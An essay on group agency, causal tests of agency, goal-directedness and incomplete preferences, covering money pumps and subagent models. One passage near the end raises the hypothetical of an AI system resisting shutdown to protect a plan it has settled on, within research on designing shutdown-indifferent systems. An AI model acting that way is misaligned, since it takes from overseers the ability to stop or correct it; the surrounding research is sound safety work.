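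The thirty strangers did not meet the tests for being one agent while they were waiting for the bus. Each had beliefs about the timetable, but they had no way to combine those beliefs into a view the group could act on. Once they have a plan, a record of the money and someone to carry out the plan, they arguably meet the tests. The group's view need not be one that every member holds. It may even be inconsistent when each member's views are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

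These conditions describe functions that very simple things can perform. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature, a dial holds the target, and a switch responds to the difference between them. Anyone who doesn't want to call this an agent has to explain why the strip doesn't really represent the temperature, and the three conditions alone don't explain that.

Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of purposes, acquiescence by the members, constructing a voice for the group, authorising that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The passengers could meet all five, for instance by authorising one of them to sign a contract with the coach company. Nerve cells can't authorise anything, so the longer list is of little use for deciding whether a brain is one agent.

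In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) finds a puzzle in Pettit's theory. On this theory, a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But only agents can undertake something, so the collection seems to need agency before it can acquire it. One possible solution is for each person to promise separately to accept the arrangement if the others do. These promises set up the procedure, and the group starts to decide things only afterwards. The puzzle doesn't arise for a brain, because its parts never had to agree to work together.

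### Ismael's ship

Dennett has also compared the mind to a termite colony. *Saving the Baby* (Ismael 2006) quotes a passage by Dennett and Nicholas Humphrey in which the colony builds mounds, organises foraging expeditions and raids its neighbours, though each termite only goes about its own business, without a master plan. On this view, the self is a useful fiction. The brain produces a running story about an "I" who decides things, but the story doesn't control what the body does.

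Ismael agrees that there is no little commander in the brain but argues that the story has a function. Her model is a ship with its crew and instruments. The crew take readings, which a computer turns into a position on a map. The computer compares the position with the destination, works out a course and sends orders to the crew. Then the cycle repeats. The crew could be automata with no idea where the ship is. Only the map represents the ship's position, but the computer uses it to steer the whole ship.

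In a termite colony, information goes straight from each sense to whatever acts on it, with no shared map. On the view that Ismael attributes to Dennett, the brain does build a map and deliberate over it, but the result is expressed only in speech, while other systems control behaviour. On a ship with a map, you could test whether the map affects steering by moving the ship's marker ten miles east. The ship will change course if the crew steers by the map; otherwise, only what the captain tells visitors will change.

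Ismael argues that evolution wouldn't have produced equipment that uses so many resources if it did nothing to guide behaviour. This argument is fairly weak, because a story that didn't guide the teller's behaviour could still be useful by influencing other people. A better argument is that a map lets a system respond differently to the same stimulus depending on where it is, and head for a destination it can't yet see. People do both. For example, the clock striking eleven matters more to the accountant when she has a deadline in the morning. Ismael also finds passages in which Dennett calls the storytelling machinery a control centre, so she may disagree with only some of what he has written.

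The map unifies the ship by putting information from different sources into one frame, so that a bang detected by one part can be connected with a flash detected by another. It also replaces conflicting reports with a single answer, as a supreme court issues one ruling even when its justices disagree. The parts that contributed to the answer then act on it. Ismael doesn't identify the self with the machinery that produces the answer.

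This is a plausible account of what makes a person one agent, but it would be too strict as a general test. Clams, as far as anyone knows, have no map with themselves marked on it, and bacteria almost certainly don't. Yet even bacteria are agents on some of the accounts described earlier.

### Rational response and faithful models

Moving the marker on the map is a causal experiment. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) build a mathematical test from such experiments. Like Dennett, they attribute agency to a group when doing so predicts its behaviour, but they also require the predictions to remain correct when someone changes how the parts work.

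Their models have two layers. The first contains ordinary variables, such as a driver's choice of road and the time of arrival. The second contains a rule for each ordinary variable that sets how the variable depends on its causes and on chance. The rule for a decision is the decision-maker's policy. A policy can depend on other rules. For example, if roadworks change how long the main road takes, the driver may adopt a new policy for choosing roads.

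Let c be the context, meaning the rules for all the other variables, and let U be a utility function over the ordinary variables. The decision-maker responds rationally to U if, in every possible context c, its policy π(c) satisfies

π(c) ∈ argmax E[U | π′, c], taken over all available policies π′.

A system responds rationally to a utility function U if it always chooses a policy with the highest expected utility, given how everything else works, and would still do so if everything else worked differently. Jørgensen and colleagues call this "best response" rationality, and allow for other standards. Anything that responds rationally to U is an agent with respect to U.

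On its own, this definition is very easy to satisfy. If U gives the same number to every outcome, then every policy maximises it and every variable is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two contexts. A thermostat that closes its switch below 20 degrees would keep doing so if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, whereas a person in the room would soon start using the switch differently. The thermostat's policy doesn't depend on the context, so it is not a non-trivial agent.

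To apply this to a group, you need a detailed model of the members and a simple model in which the group is one decision-maker. A mapping τ translates the values of the detailed variables V into values of the simple variables V*. A second mapping, ω, translates changes in the detailed rules into changes in the simple ones. The simple model is faithful if

P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

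for every change y that ω covers, including no change at all. You can change the detailed model and then summarise what happens, or summarise the change and make it in the simple model, and the results must agree. If the rules allow several stable outcomes, the simple model must reproduce all of them. The model is a "strong" abstraction if every possible setting of the simple rules corresponds to something you could do to the detailed ones.

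On this approach, the same people can be many agents in one model and a single agent in another. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a separate mathematical treatment of such levels. It represents an agent by a set of possible acts, its environment by a set of possible states, and the result by a function that gives an outcome for each pair of act and state. In a company, for example, a sales assistant can be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole firm, but not of the finance department. The whole can also have options that its members lack, as when thirty passengers hire a coach that none of them could afford alone. This describes what a composite can do, but finding out whether it is pursuing anything takes further work.

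### The actor and the critic

The main worked example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In a common design, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the reward each will bring. Jørgensen and colleagues use a one-step version in which the actor chooses action 0 or 1. The action affects whether the world ends up in state 0 or state 1, and the state affects the chance of a reward of 1.

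The actor's utility is the critic's score for the action the actor chooses, and the critic's utility is the negative squared error of its prediction. So neither one's utility is the reward. The actor's utility can be just as high when the critic's score is inflated as when the action leads to a real reward. The critic's utility is the same whether it correctly predicts that a reward is impossible or that it is certain.

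Let sₐ be the probability of state 1 after action a, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of reward in the two states. The critic's best response is to score each action at its true expected reward:

Q(a) = (1 − sₐ)r₀ + sₐr₁.

Suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action 1 with probability 0.9, and that the chance of reward is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. Then

Q(0) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

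Q(1) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

and the actor chooses action 1. Now swap the rewards, so that state 0 pays 0.8 and state 1 pays 0.2. The critic's scores become 0.62 and 0.26, and the actor switches to action 0. In both cases the pair takes the action with the higher expected reward.

The simple model leaves out the critic and contains only the state, the reward and one decision-maker. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one and that its decision-maker responds rationally to a utility function equal to the reward. So the pair maximises the reward, though neither part has that as its goal.

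The proof solves a puzzle about incentives by showing that the system can legitimately be redrawn as a single agent. A standard way of reading incentives off causal diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, yet the whole system clearly steers towards whichever state gives more reward. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that redrawing the system as a single agent would explain this, but they gave no argument that the redrawing was legitimate.

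The mapping ω covers changes to the actor's policy, the state and the reward, but the critic has no counterpart in the single-agent model. If someone froze the critic's scores at 0.38 and 0.74 and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1, and the single-agent model would predict the wrong action. The actor and critic therefore act as one agent only while the critic keeps updating its scores to match the rewards.

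### A shared goal is not enough

Parts with the same goal do not always make up a single agent more easily than an actor and a critic do. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents who share a utility function. Both get 2 if they both choose option 1, 1 if they both choose option 0, and 0 if they choose differently.

Two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, and both prefer the same one. If each expects the other to go to the worse café, each does best by going there too, so meeting at either café is a stable outcome. A single agent who controlled both friends would always send them to the better one. The simple model is therefore not faithful, because it has only one outcome while the detailed model has two.

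If each friend instead chooses as though the other will adapt, both go to the better café, and the single-agent model describes them accurately. Whether the friends make up one agent therefore depends partly on how they reason about each other.

### When no agent can emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some systems can't form a non-trivial agent at the higher level. Suppose that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and that two further conditions hold:

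- The parts that make up the supposed agent's decision have fixed rules, which stay the same whatever the rules for everything else.
- The translation of the decision's inputs loses no information, so that different detailed inputs never become the same simple input.

Then the decision-maker in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent, because a non-trivial agent has to respond differently in at least two contexts. However the context changes, the parts' rules stay the same, so the parts respond to each input as before. Because the translation keeps all the inputs distinct, the response to each input in the simple model also stays the same.

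A thousand thermostats in a building, each with a fixed rule, can produce a complicated pattern of heating, but together they won't adapt if someone replaces all the heaters with coolers.

The condition about inputs matters. Suppose a heater runs at half power at 15 degrees and full power at 5, and the simple model records both temperatures as "cold". In a harsher winter, "cold" will lead to full power more often, which will look like a new policy although no rule has changed. The condition also fails for people, because a description of a person's beliefs and choices treats vast numbers of arrangements of atoms as the same. So although people's atoms obey fixed laws, the proposition doesn't show that people can't be agents. Jørgensen and colleagues present the result as a first example of a theorem that rules out higher-level agency, and leave a fuller theory for future work.

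### Countries that vote

Real groups will rarely fit a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated ones came. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen i of country c has the utility function

U = a q − b q² − d Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers then lowered the citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

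The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, A q − B q² − D Q². Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives the country's best response to the others:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

The researchers trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 new ones. They compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any change.

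They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the median vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Error of the country-as-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
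|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. Under VCG, the country maximises the sum of its citizens' utility functions, which has exactly the form the simple model assumes, with A as the sum of the citizens' a's and so on. So in theory the model fits VCG perfectly, and the remaining 5% of the error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The result for median voting is more interesting, because a country that follows its median voter was not guaranteed to behave like an agent with this kind of utility function.

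Treating the random dictator country as one agent with lasting preferences doesn't help to predict what it does, but it could still be a different agent after each draw. Once someone is drawn, the country does just what that person wants, and it would be hard to find a more unified agent. The next draw may pick someone with different preferences, and no model can predict who it will be, so much of the prediction error may come from this randomness.

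### Does everything maximise something?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that something can be a perfect utility maximiser without being goal-directed. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* explains, this robot doesn't want to twitch for as long as possible, but it maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever its actual twitches bring about and 0 to everything else. You can construct such a function for any behaviour.

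Shah is right that the existence of such a function shows nothing about goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that if it is a good idea for you to model something as a utility maximiser, it will seem goal-directed, at least to you. It isn't a good idea to model the robot this way, because you would have to know every twitch before you could write the function down, and the function would then predict nothing you didn't already know, just as attributing to the lectern a desire to stay put predicts nothing new.

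If the robot twitches in a fixed pattern, its policy is the same in every context, so under the causal test it is at most a trivial agent. But suppose it twitches left when the floor is slippery and right when it isn't, and gains nothing by the change. With a constant utility function, every policy is a best response, so the robot responds rationally. Its policy also varies with the context, so it meets the definition of a non-trivial agent, which doesn't exclude things that adapt to no purpose.

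The obvious fix is to require a utility function that makes some policies worse than others, and to choose it, or at least its general form, before seeing the behaviour it is meant to predict. The critic and countries examples already meet this requirement. In the critic example, the utility function is the reward. In the countries example, the researchers chose its form in advance and tested it on changes the network had not seen.

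### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Someone still has to choose the variables, the utility function and the standard of rationality. Partly for this reason, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It mainly criticizes a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a mouse in a maze, for example, by how well its moves fit the hypothesis that it is trying to reach some cheese.

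In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the cheese. The same may happen if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Behaviour can't reveal a goal in these situations, but it can in others, since putting the cheese back would soon show which mouse was looking for it.

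It is harder to say exactly which goal a mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Offering it cream cheese or moving the cheese to another maze would rule out some of these, but several descriptions would always fit the results equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard are probably right that no list of experiments would settle the question. But we can still be sure that the mouse has some goal, unlike a stone.

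A more practical problem is that behavior is harder to interpret when agents interact. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing, and it may also be guessing what the first will think. The calculation needed to interpret its behavior grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious difficulty for any test of composites, because their parts interact all the time. It is also a reason to want a faithful model of the whole, which could let us avoid calculating what each of a thousand citizens will do.

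Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can do the same job. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because a network's weights determine how it sorts. If the two groups sort differently, the difference must be somewhere in the weights, even if these classifiers couldn't find it.

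Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measurement shows how a system relates to the framework someone used to model it. They accept that the measurements can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their view is close to Dennett's, that we choose the stance but not how well it works. Researchers who agree on the variables, the utility function and the changes to test should also agree that the actor and critic act as one agent and that the two friends may not.

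They may still disagree about the variables. Suppose an e-mail moves the accountant's deadline to Friday, and she goes to bed. You can treat the e-mail as an input to a policy she had all along, to stay up only if the accounts were due in the morning. Or you can treat the new deadline as a change of context and say she changed her policy in response. She shows non-trivial agency only under the second description, and the definition doesn't settle which one to use.

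## Whether an agent needs a utility function

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent by the utility function it responds to. Some writers on AI go further and argue that any competent agent must have a utility function, because others could exploit an agent without one. If they are right, a mind whose parts want different things must settle on a single utility function or remain open to exploitation.

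### Where completeness comes in

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses a careful version of this idea. An agent that doesn't give outcomes consistent scores and maximise the average will sometimes do worse by its own standards than it could have done, though the situations in which this happens may never come up. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the usual argument about AI in three steps:

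1. According to certain theorems, any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The coffee drinker who pays three pennies to get back his original cup follows a dominated strategy, since he could have kept both the cup and the pennies.

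Thornley examined the theorems people cite for step 1 and found that none implies it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects a utility function with four axioms and doesn't concern losing money. Leonard Savage's theorem is similar but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they put no limits on what that person wants. The complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that a policy for acting on observations escapes domination only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. However, it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so step 1 needs a separate argument for completeness.

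The essay's title provoked a long dispute. One critic offered a theorem to show that coherence theorems do exist. Suppose an agent has a price for every move from one state of the world to another, positive if it would pay to move and negative if someone would have to pay it. Suppose also that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay two pennies to go from state 1 to state 2 and one penny to go from 2 to 3, it must demand at least three to go back from 3 to 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles. The critic granted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. They ended up largely agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made the mistake.

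Having to choose between two options doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete, because the agent can pick arbitrarily without counting the options as equally good. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave you still without a preference. In that case you are not indifferent between the egg and the album, and your preferences leave them unranked.

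The mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide which of two alternatives she prefers.

### A committee that orders pizza

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that doesn't rank some of its options against each other. The agent prefers any topping to plain pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has.

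Two subagents can produce this behaviour. One assigns utility 1 to any pizza with pepperoni and 0 to any without, and the other does the same for mushrooms. The agent accepts a swap only if neither subagent loses utility and at least one gains. The first four pizzas in this table are from Wentworth's example, and the added cold pepperoni pizza makes the example's consequences easier to see.

| Pizza | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent |
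|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Cold pepperoni | 0.9 | 0 |

The composite will trade a plain pizza for any other, and any other pizza for one with both pepperoni and mushroom. It won't trade pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse, because the subagent that prefers the topping given up would lose.

With only the first four pizzas, a single utility function could still predict every swap. It would give 0 to plain, 1 to pepperoni, 1 to mushroom and 2 to both, with the added rule that the composite never swaps between equals. No single utility function works once cold pepperoni is added. The composite won't swap mushroom for hot or cold pepperoni, or the reverse, so all three would need the same number. But it always swaps cold pepperoni for hot, so hot would need a higher number. A lottery with a 90% chance of pepperoni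 and a 10% chance of plain would also rule out a single utility function, because it too is worth 0.9 to one subagent and 0 to the other.

A trader can't run a money pump on this composite either. Every swap it accepts raises the sum of the two utilities, because neither subagent loses and at least one gains. So no series of accepted swaps can return it to a pizza it has given up, or leave it with one it ranks below the pizza it started with. Charging a penny for each swap makes no difference if both subagents dislike losing money, because the composite then accepts only swaps that also make up for the penny.

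The sum matches every preference the composite has but adds others, so it is not the composite's utility function. For example, it gives 0.9 to cold pepperoni and 1 to mushroom, so an agent maximizing it would swap the first for the second, which the composite refuses to do. *Why Subagents?* calls a function like this a weak utility function.

Wentworth was mainly interested in financial markets. They seem very hard to exploit, but Wentworth argued that in general they have no utility function. How a market responds to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on earlier trades. A person's choices can also depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. *Why Subagents?* treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states.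 Nobody can move directly from one to the other, so the traveller never has to rank them, and a committee can represent the remaining preferences. Separating states like this is legitimate if the past really changes what the agent will accept. But as with the coffee drinker's cups, any behaviour would fit if there were no limit on how states could be redescribed.

### Sets of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that a theory without completeness would use several numbers in place of one, but did not work it out. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) instead sought a single function that agrees with whatever preferences the agent has, as the sum does for the pizzas. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, but Aumann (1964) showed in a correction that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences, or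 under a stronger continuity assumption.

A single function of this kind loses information, because nobody can tell from it which options the agent leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep the information by using a set of utility functions, U. For any two lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

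where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. The agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when every function in the set does. If the functions disagree, the agent leaves the two lotteries unranked.

Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists if and only if the preferences are transitive, rank every lottery at least as high as itself, and satisfy independence and a version of continuity. This version requires that if two series of lotteries approach limits, and each lottery in the first series ranks at least as high as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit ranks at least as high as the second. The outcomes must also form a compact metric space, which any finite list of outcomes does. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the result reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

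The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, covers agents that have to form their own probabilities, and also ends up with a set, this time of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. At least one member of the set must be an ordinary pair of a probability distribution and a utility function.

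Even if an agent's preferences are incomplete, we can still use decision theory to predict that it will refuse any option that every utility function in the set ranks below another available option, though we can't always predict which of the remaining options it will take.

### From hot pepperoni to cold

An agent that leaves two options unranked may end up worse off if it is willing to swap either for the other. Suppose an agent has the committee's preferences and will swap between pizzas it doesn't rank. It starts with hot pepperoni. A trader offers mushroom, and the agent accepts, since it doesn't prefer hot pepperoni to mushroom. The trader then offers cold pepperoni, and the agent accepts again, since it doesn't prefer mushroom to cold pepperoni. It now has a cold pizza when it could have kept the hot one, and this happens even if it knew about both offers in advance. The philosopher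 Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

The agent's preferences permit each of these swaps but don't require either. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent ranks below one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up hot pepperoni, it refuses cold pepperoni and keeps the mushroom pizza. It doesn't prefer cold pepperoni to mushroom, so it loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses.

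Thornley shows that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy forbids it to take Y because Y is worse than X. If Z is worse than Y, then by transitivity Z is also worse than X, so the policy forbids Z too. The policy therefore never makes the agent pass up Y for something worse. The agent also always has a permitted option, because it looks ahead and gives up X only if it can then get something that isn't worse than X.

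Gustafsson replies that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Once the agent holds the mushroom pizza, the hot pepperoni is no longer available, so it shouldn't matter, and taking the cold pepperoni can't be irrational. But the two swaps together are irrational, so the first swap must be the mistake. Gustafsson concludes that an agent must refuse to give up A when this would leave it choosing between B and something slightly worse than A. He then uses this requirement to build a money pump in which incomplete preferences compel the agent to lose.

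Thornley answers that an agent that remembers what it turned down avoids this money pump too. This seems right as a prediction about how capable agents will behave, since such a memory is useful and easy to keep. It doesn't refute Gustafsson's claim about rationality, but anyone who accepts that claim has to explain why using the memory to avoid a sure loss would be irrational.

### A gain the committee misses

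The committee in *Why Subagents?* never makes the first swap, so this money pump can't exploit it. But Thornley points out that refusing such swaps can also make the committee miss a better outcome. Suppose it starts with cold pepperoni pizza. A trader offers to swap it for mushroom and, if the committee accepts, will then offer to swap the mushroom for hot pepperoni. The pepperoni subagent vetoes the first swap because its utility would fall from 0.9 to 0. The committee keeps the cold pepperoni, although both swaps together would have raised that subagent's utility to 1 and left the other's at 0.

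Missed gains of this kind led Wentworth to change position four years after *Why Subagents?*. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, credit the AI safety researcher Nate Soares with the argument that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy after all. Their example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
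| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

From time to time, someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, chosen at random, and either of them can veto the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. That might be unfair if one kind of offer comes up more often than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each veto lapses. They choose the probabilities so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Suppose the contract changes a tenth of all evenings from mushroom to anchovy and another tenth from anchovy to pepperoni. Overall, a tenth of the evenings change from mushroom to pepperoni.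 David's average utility rises by 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, and John's by 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1.

The argument applies whenever an agent prefers B to A and leaves a third option, C, unranked against both. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. Hot pepperoni, cold pepperoni and mushroom meet this condition, but Wentworth's original four pizzas don't. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them by assigning unranked options the same number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have a reason to keep signing contracts until the composite has a utility function.

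They acknowledge several gaps. John and David think ahead when they sign but consider only the next pizza when they trade. The two also need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no contract that both find attractive. Bargaining may also fail. If two castaways expect a rescue boat with room for one, both may refuse any deal, and neither can compensate the other later.

### The replies

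Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that the committee misses the gain because of how it chooses, not because its preferences are incomplete. An agent that looked ahead would see that accepting mushroom leads to an offer of hot pepperoni, so it would trade away the cold pepperoni. It might then keep the mushroom pizza or take the hot pepperoni, since it doesn't rank them. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans. It discards any plan that it ranks below another available one, and avoids any that it ranked below an alternative earlier on.

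Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. The proof requires that the agent's preferences stay the same over time and contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The simplest version also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, but Petersen removes this restriction for agents that reason backwards from the end.

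Thornley made a related reply to Wentworth and Lorell. If an agent foresees the offers, it doesn't need a contract to avoid being left with the cold pizza. If it doesn't foresee them, it won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. This reply doesn't cover the case in which a far-sighted designer, or evolution, shapes the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell had suggested this case, and their argument is strongest there.

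Even then, completing the agent's preferences may not help. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses between cold pepperoni and cold mushroom. Half the time, choosing mushroom would lead to an offer of hot pepperoni, and the other half of the time, choosing pepperoni would lead to an offer of hot mushroom. If the agent takes pepperoni with probability p, the probability that it misses a better, hot version of the topping it took is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Making it always choose one topping changes p but not this probability. The designer can gain only by knowing that some offers are more likely than others.

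A harder question is whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule will gradually come to act as if it had complete preferences. Wentworth thought this would happen at once, because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it preferred that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay.

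We can test whether an agent has incomplete preferences by giving it different choices. Offered hot pepperoni, cold pepperoni and mushroom pizza, it may take hot pepperoni or mushroom, but never cold pepperoni. If it were indifferent between hot pepperoni and mushroom, it would always choose a slightly better mushroom pizza over hot pepperoni, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences might still choose the pepperoni.

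Petersen concedes that some completion can occur when the agent meets options it had never considered. After turning down one pizza, it may have to rule out another that it could otherwise have taken. But completion is limited when the agent ranks options within classes and not between them. For example, if it ranks pepperoni pizzas by quality and mushroom pizzas by quality, but doesn't rank one kind against the other, the choice between the best pepperoni pizza and the best mushroom pizza always remains open.

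Wentworth's concern matters more when the choice is about being shut down. Thornley hopes to build AI systems that have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, so that they have no reason to influence when it happens. Wentworth objected that a system that has settled on a plan without a shutdown might act to protect that plan. Petersen agreed that incomplete preferences aren't enough to prevent this, but said that other parts of Thornley's proposal are meant to.

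### The rule for combining the subagents

One reader of *Why Subagents?* worked through more examples and concluded that the incomplete preferences come from requiring unanimity, not from having subagents. The pizza committee example supports this. If the same two subagents made every swap that raised the sum of their utilities, the committee would have complete preferences and a utility function, and would trade cold pepperoni for mushroom. Under other rules, such as majority voting, subagents with consistent preferences can produce cyclic preferences as a group. We can therefore infer little about a mind's preferences from the fact that it contains subagents unless we also know how they settle disagreements.

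Wentworth largely agreed but pointed out that unanimity is more common than it looks. Traders in a market, for example, never vote, yet each can refuse any deal that would make them worse off.

We can't safely infer subagents from incomplete preferences, either. Dubra and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine how many functions the set contains. A third subagent whose utility was the average of the other two's would never change the pizza committee's decisions, because the average can't fall unless at least one of the other two utilities does. The same preferences therefore fit a committee of two, three or infinitely many subagents. *Why Subagents?* gives a way to find the smallest committee that fits preferences over a finite set of options. For the four pizzas, that committee has two members, but the smallest committee may not match what is inside the agent.

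A person with incomplete preferences may have no subagents. According to Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, her preferences can be incomplete because she thinks several utility functions are reasonable ways to decide. She may have considered all of them carefully without any part of her favouring one over the others. People may behave roughly like committees, as Wentworth hypothesises, but we would have to study how their minds work to know whether the committee members exist.

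### Rationality and agency

Even if money pumps don't show that rational agents must have complete preferences, other arguments might. Lederman defends a principle called Negative Dominance: if you prefer one lottery to another, you should prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one of the other's. The pizza committee violates this principle. Suppose a pizza with a thin scattering of both toppings is worth 0.4 to each subagent. A coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom has an expected utility of 0.5 for each, so both vote for the toss. But however the coin lands, one subagent gets 1 and the other gets 0, and the committee doesn't rank that outcome above the scattered pizza. Lederman proves that, when the options are rich enough, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and the independence axiom.

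One could take this as a reason to have complete preferences, to give up independence, or to reject Negative Dominance. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a similar conflict to argue that value itself is complete, but notes difficulties. For example, when outcomes can be infinite, fairly weak assumptions imply that any ranking is either incomplete or has no finite description. So it remains uncertain whether an ideally rational agent would rank everything.

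Whether something is an agent at all is an easier question. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that people leave options unranked all the time, and that under orthodox theory they are irrational and get no advice. Suppose the accountant can't rank a quiet job near her family against a better-paid one abroad, and another hundred dollars a year wouldn't settle it. She still has goals and uses what she knows to pursue them. If she turned out to be irrational, that would be a criticism of her as an agent, which presupposes that she is one.

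Wentworth and Lorell's own argument requires that an agent can pursue goals without a utility function. John and David have a reason to sign their contract only because both already want things and can see how to get more of them. Likewise, a composite must already be pursuing goals if it can notice that its incomplete preferences leave it worse off and then change them.

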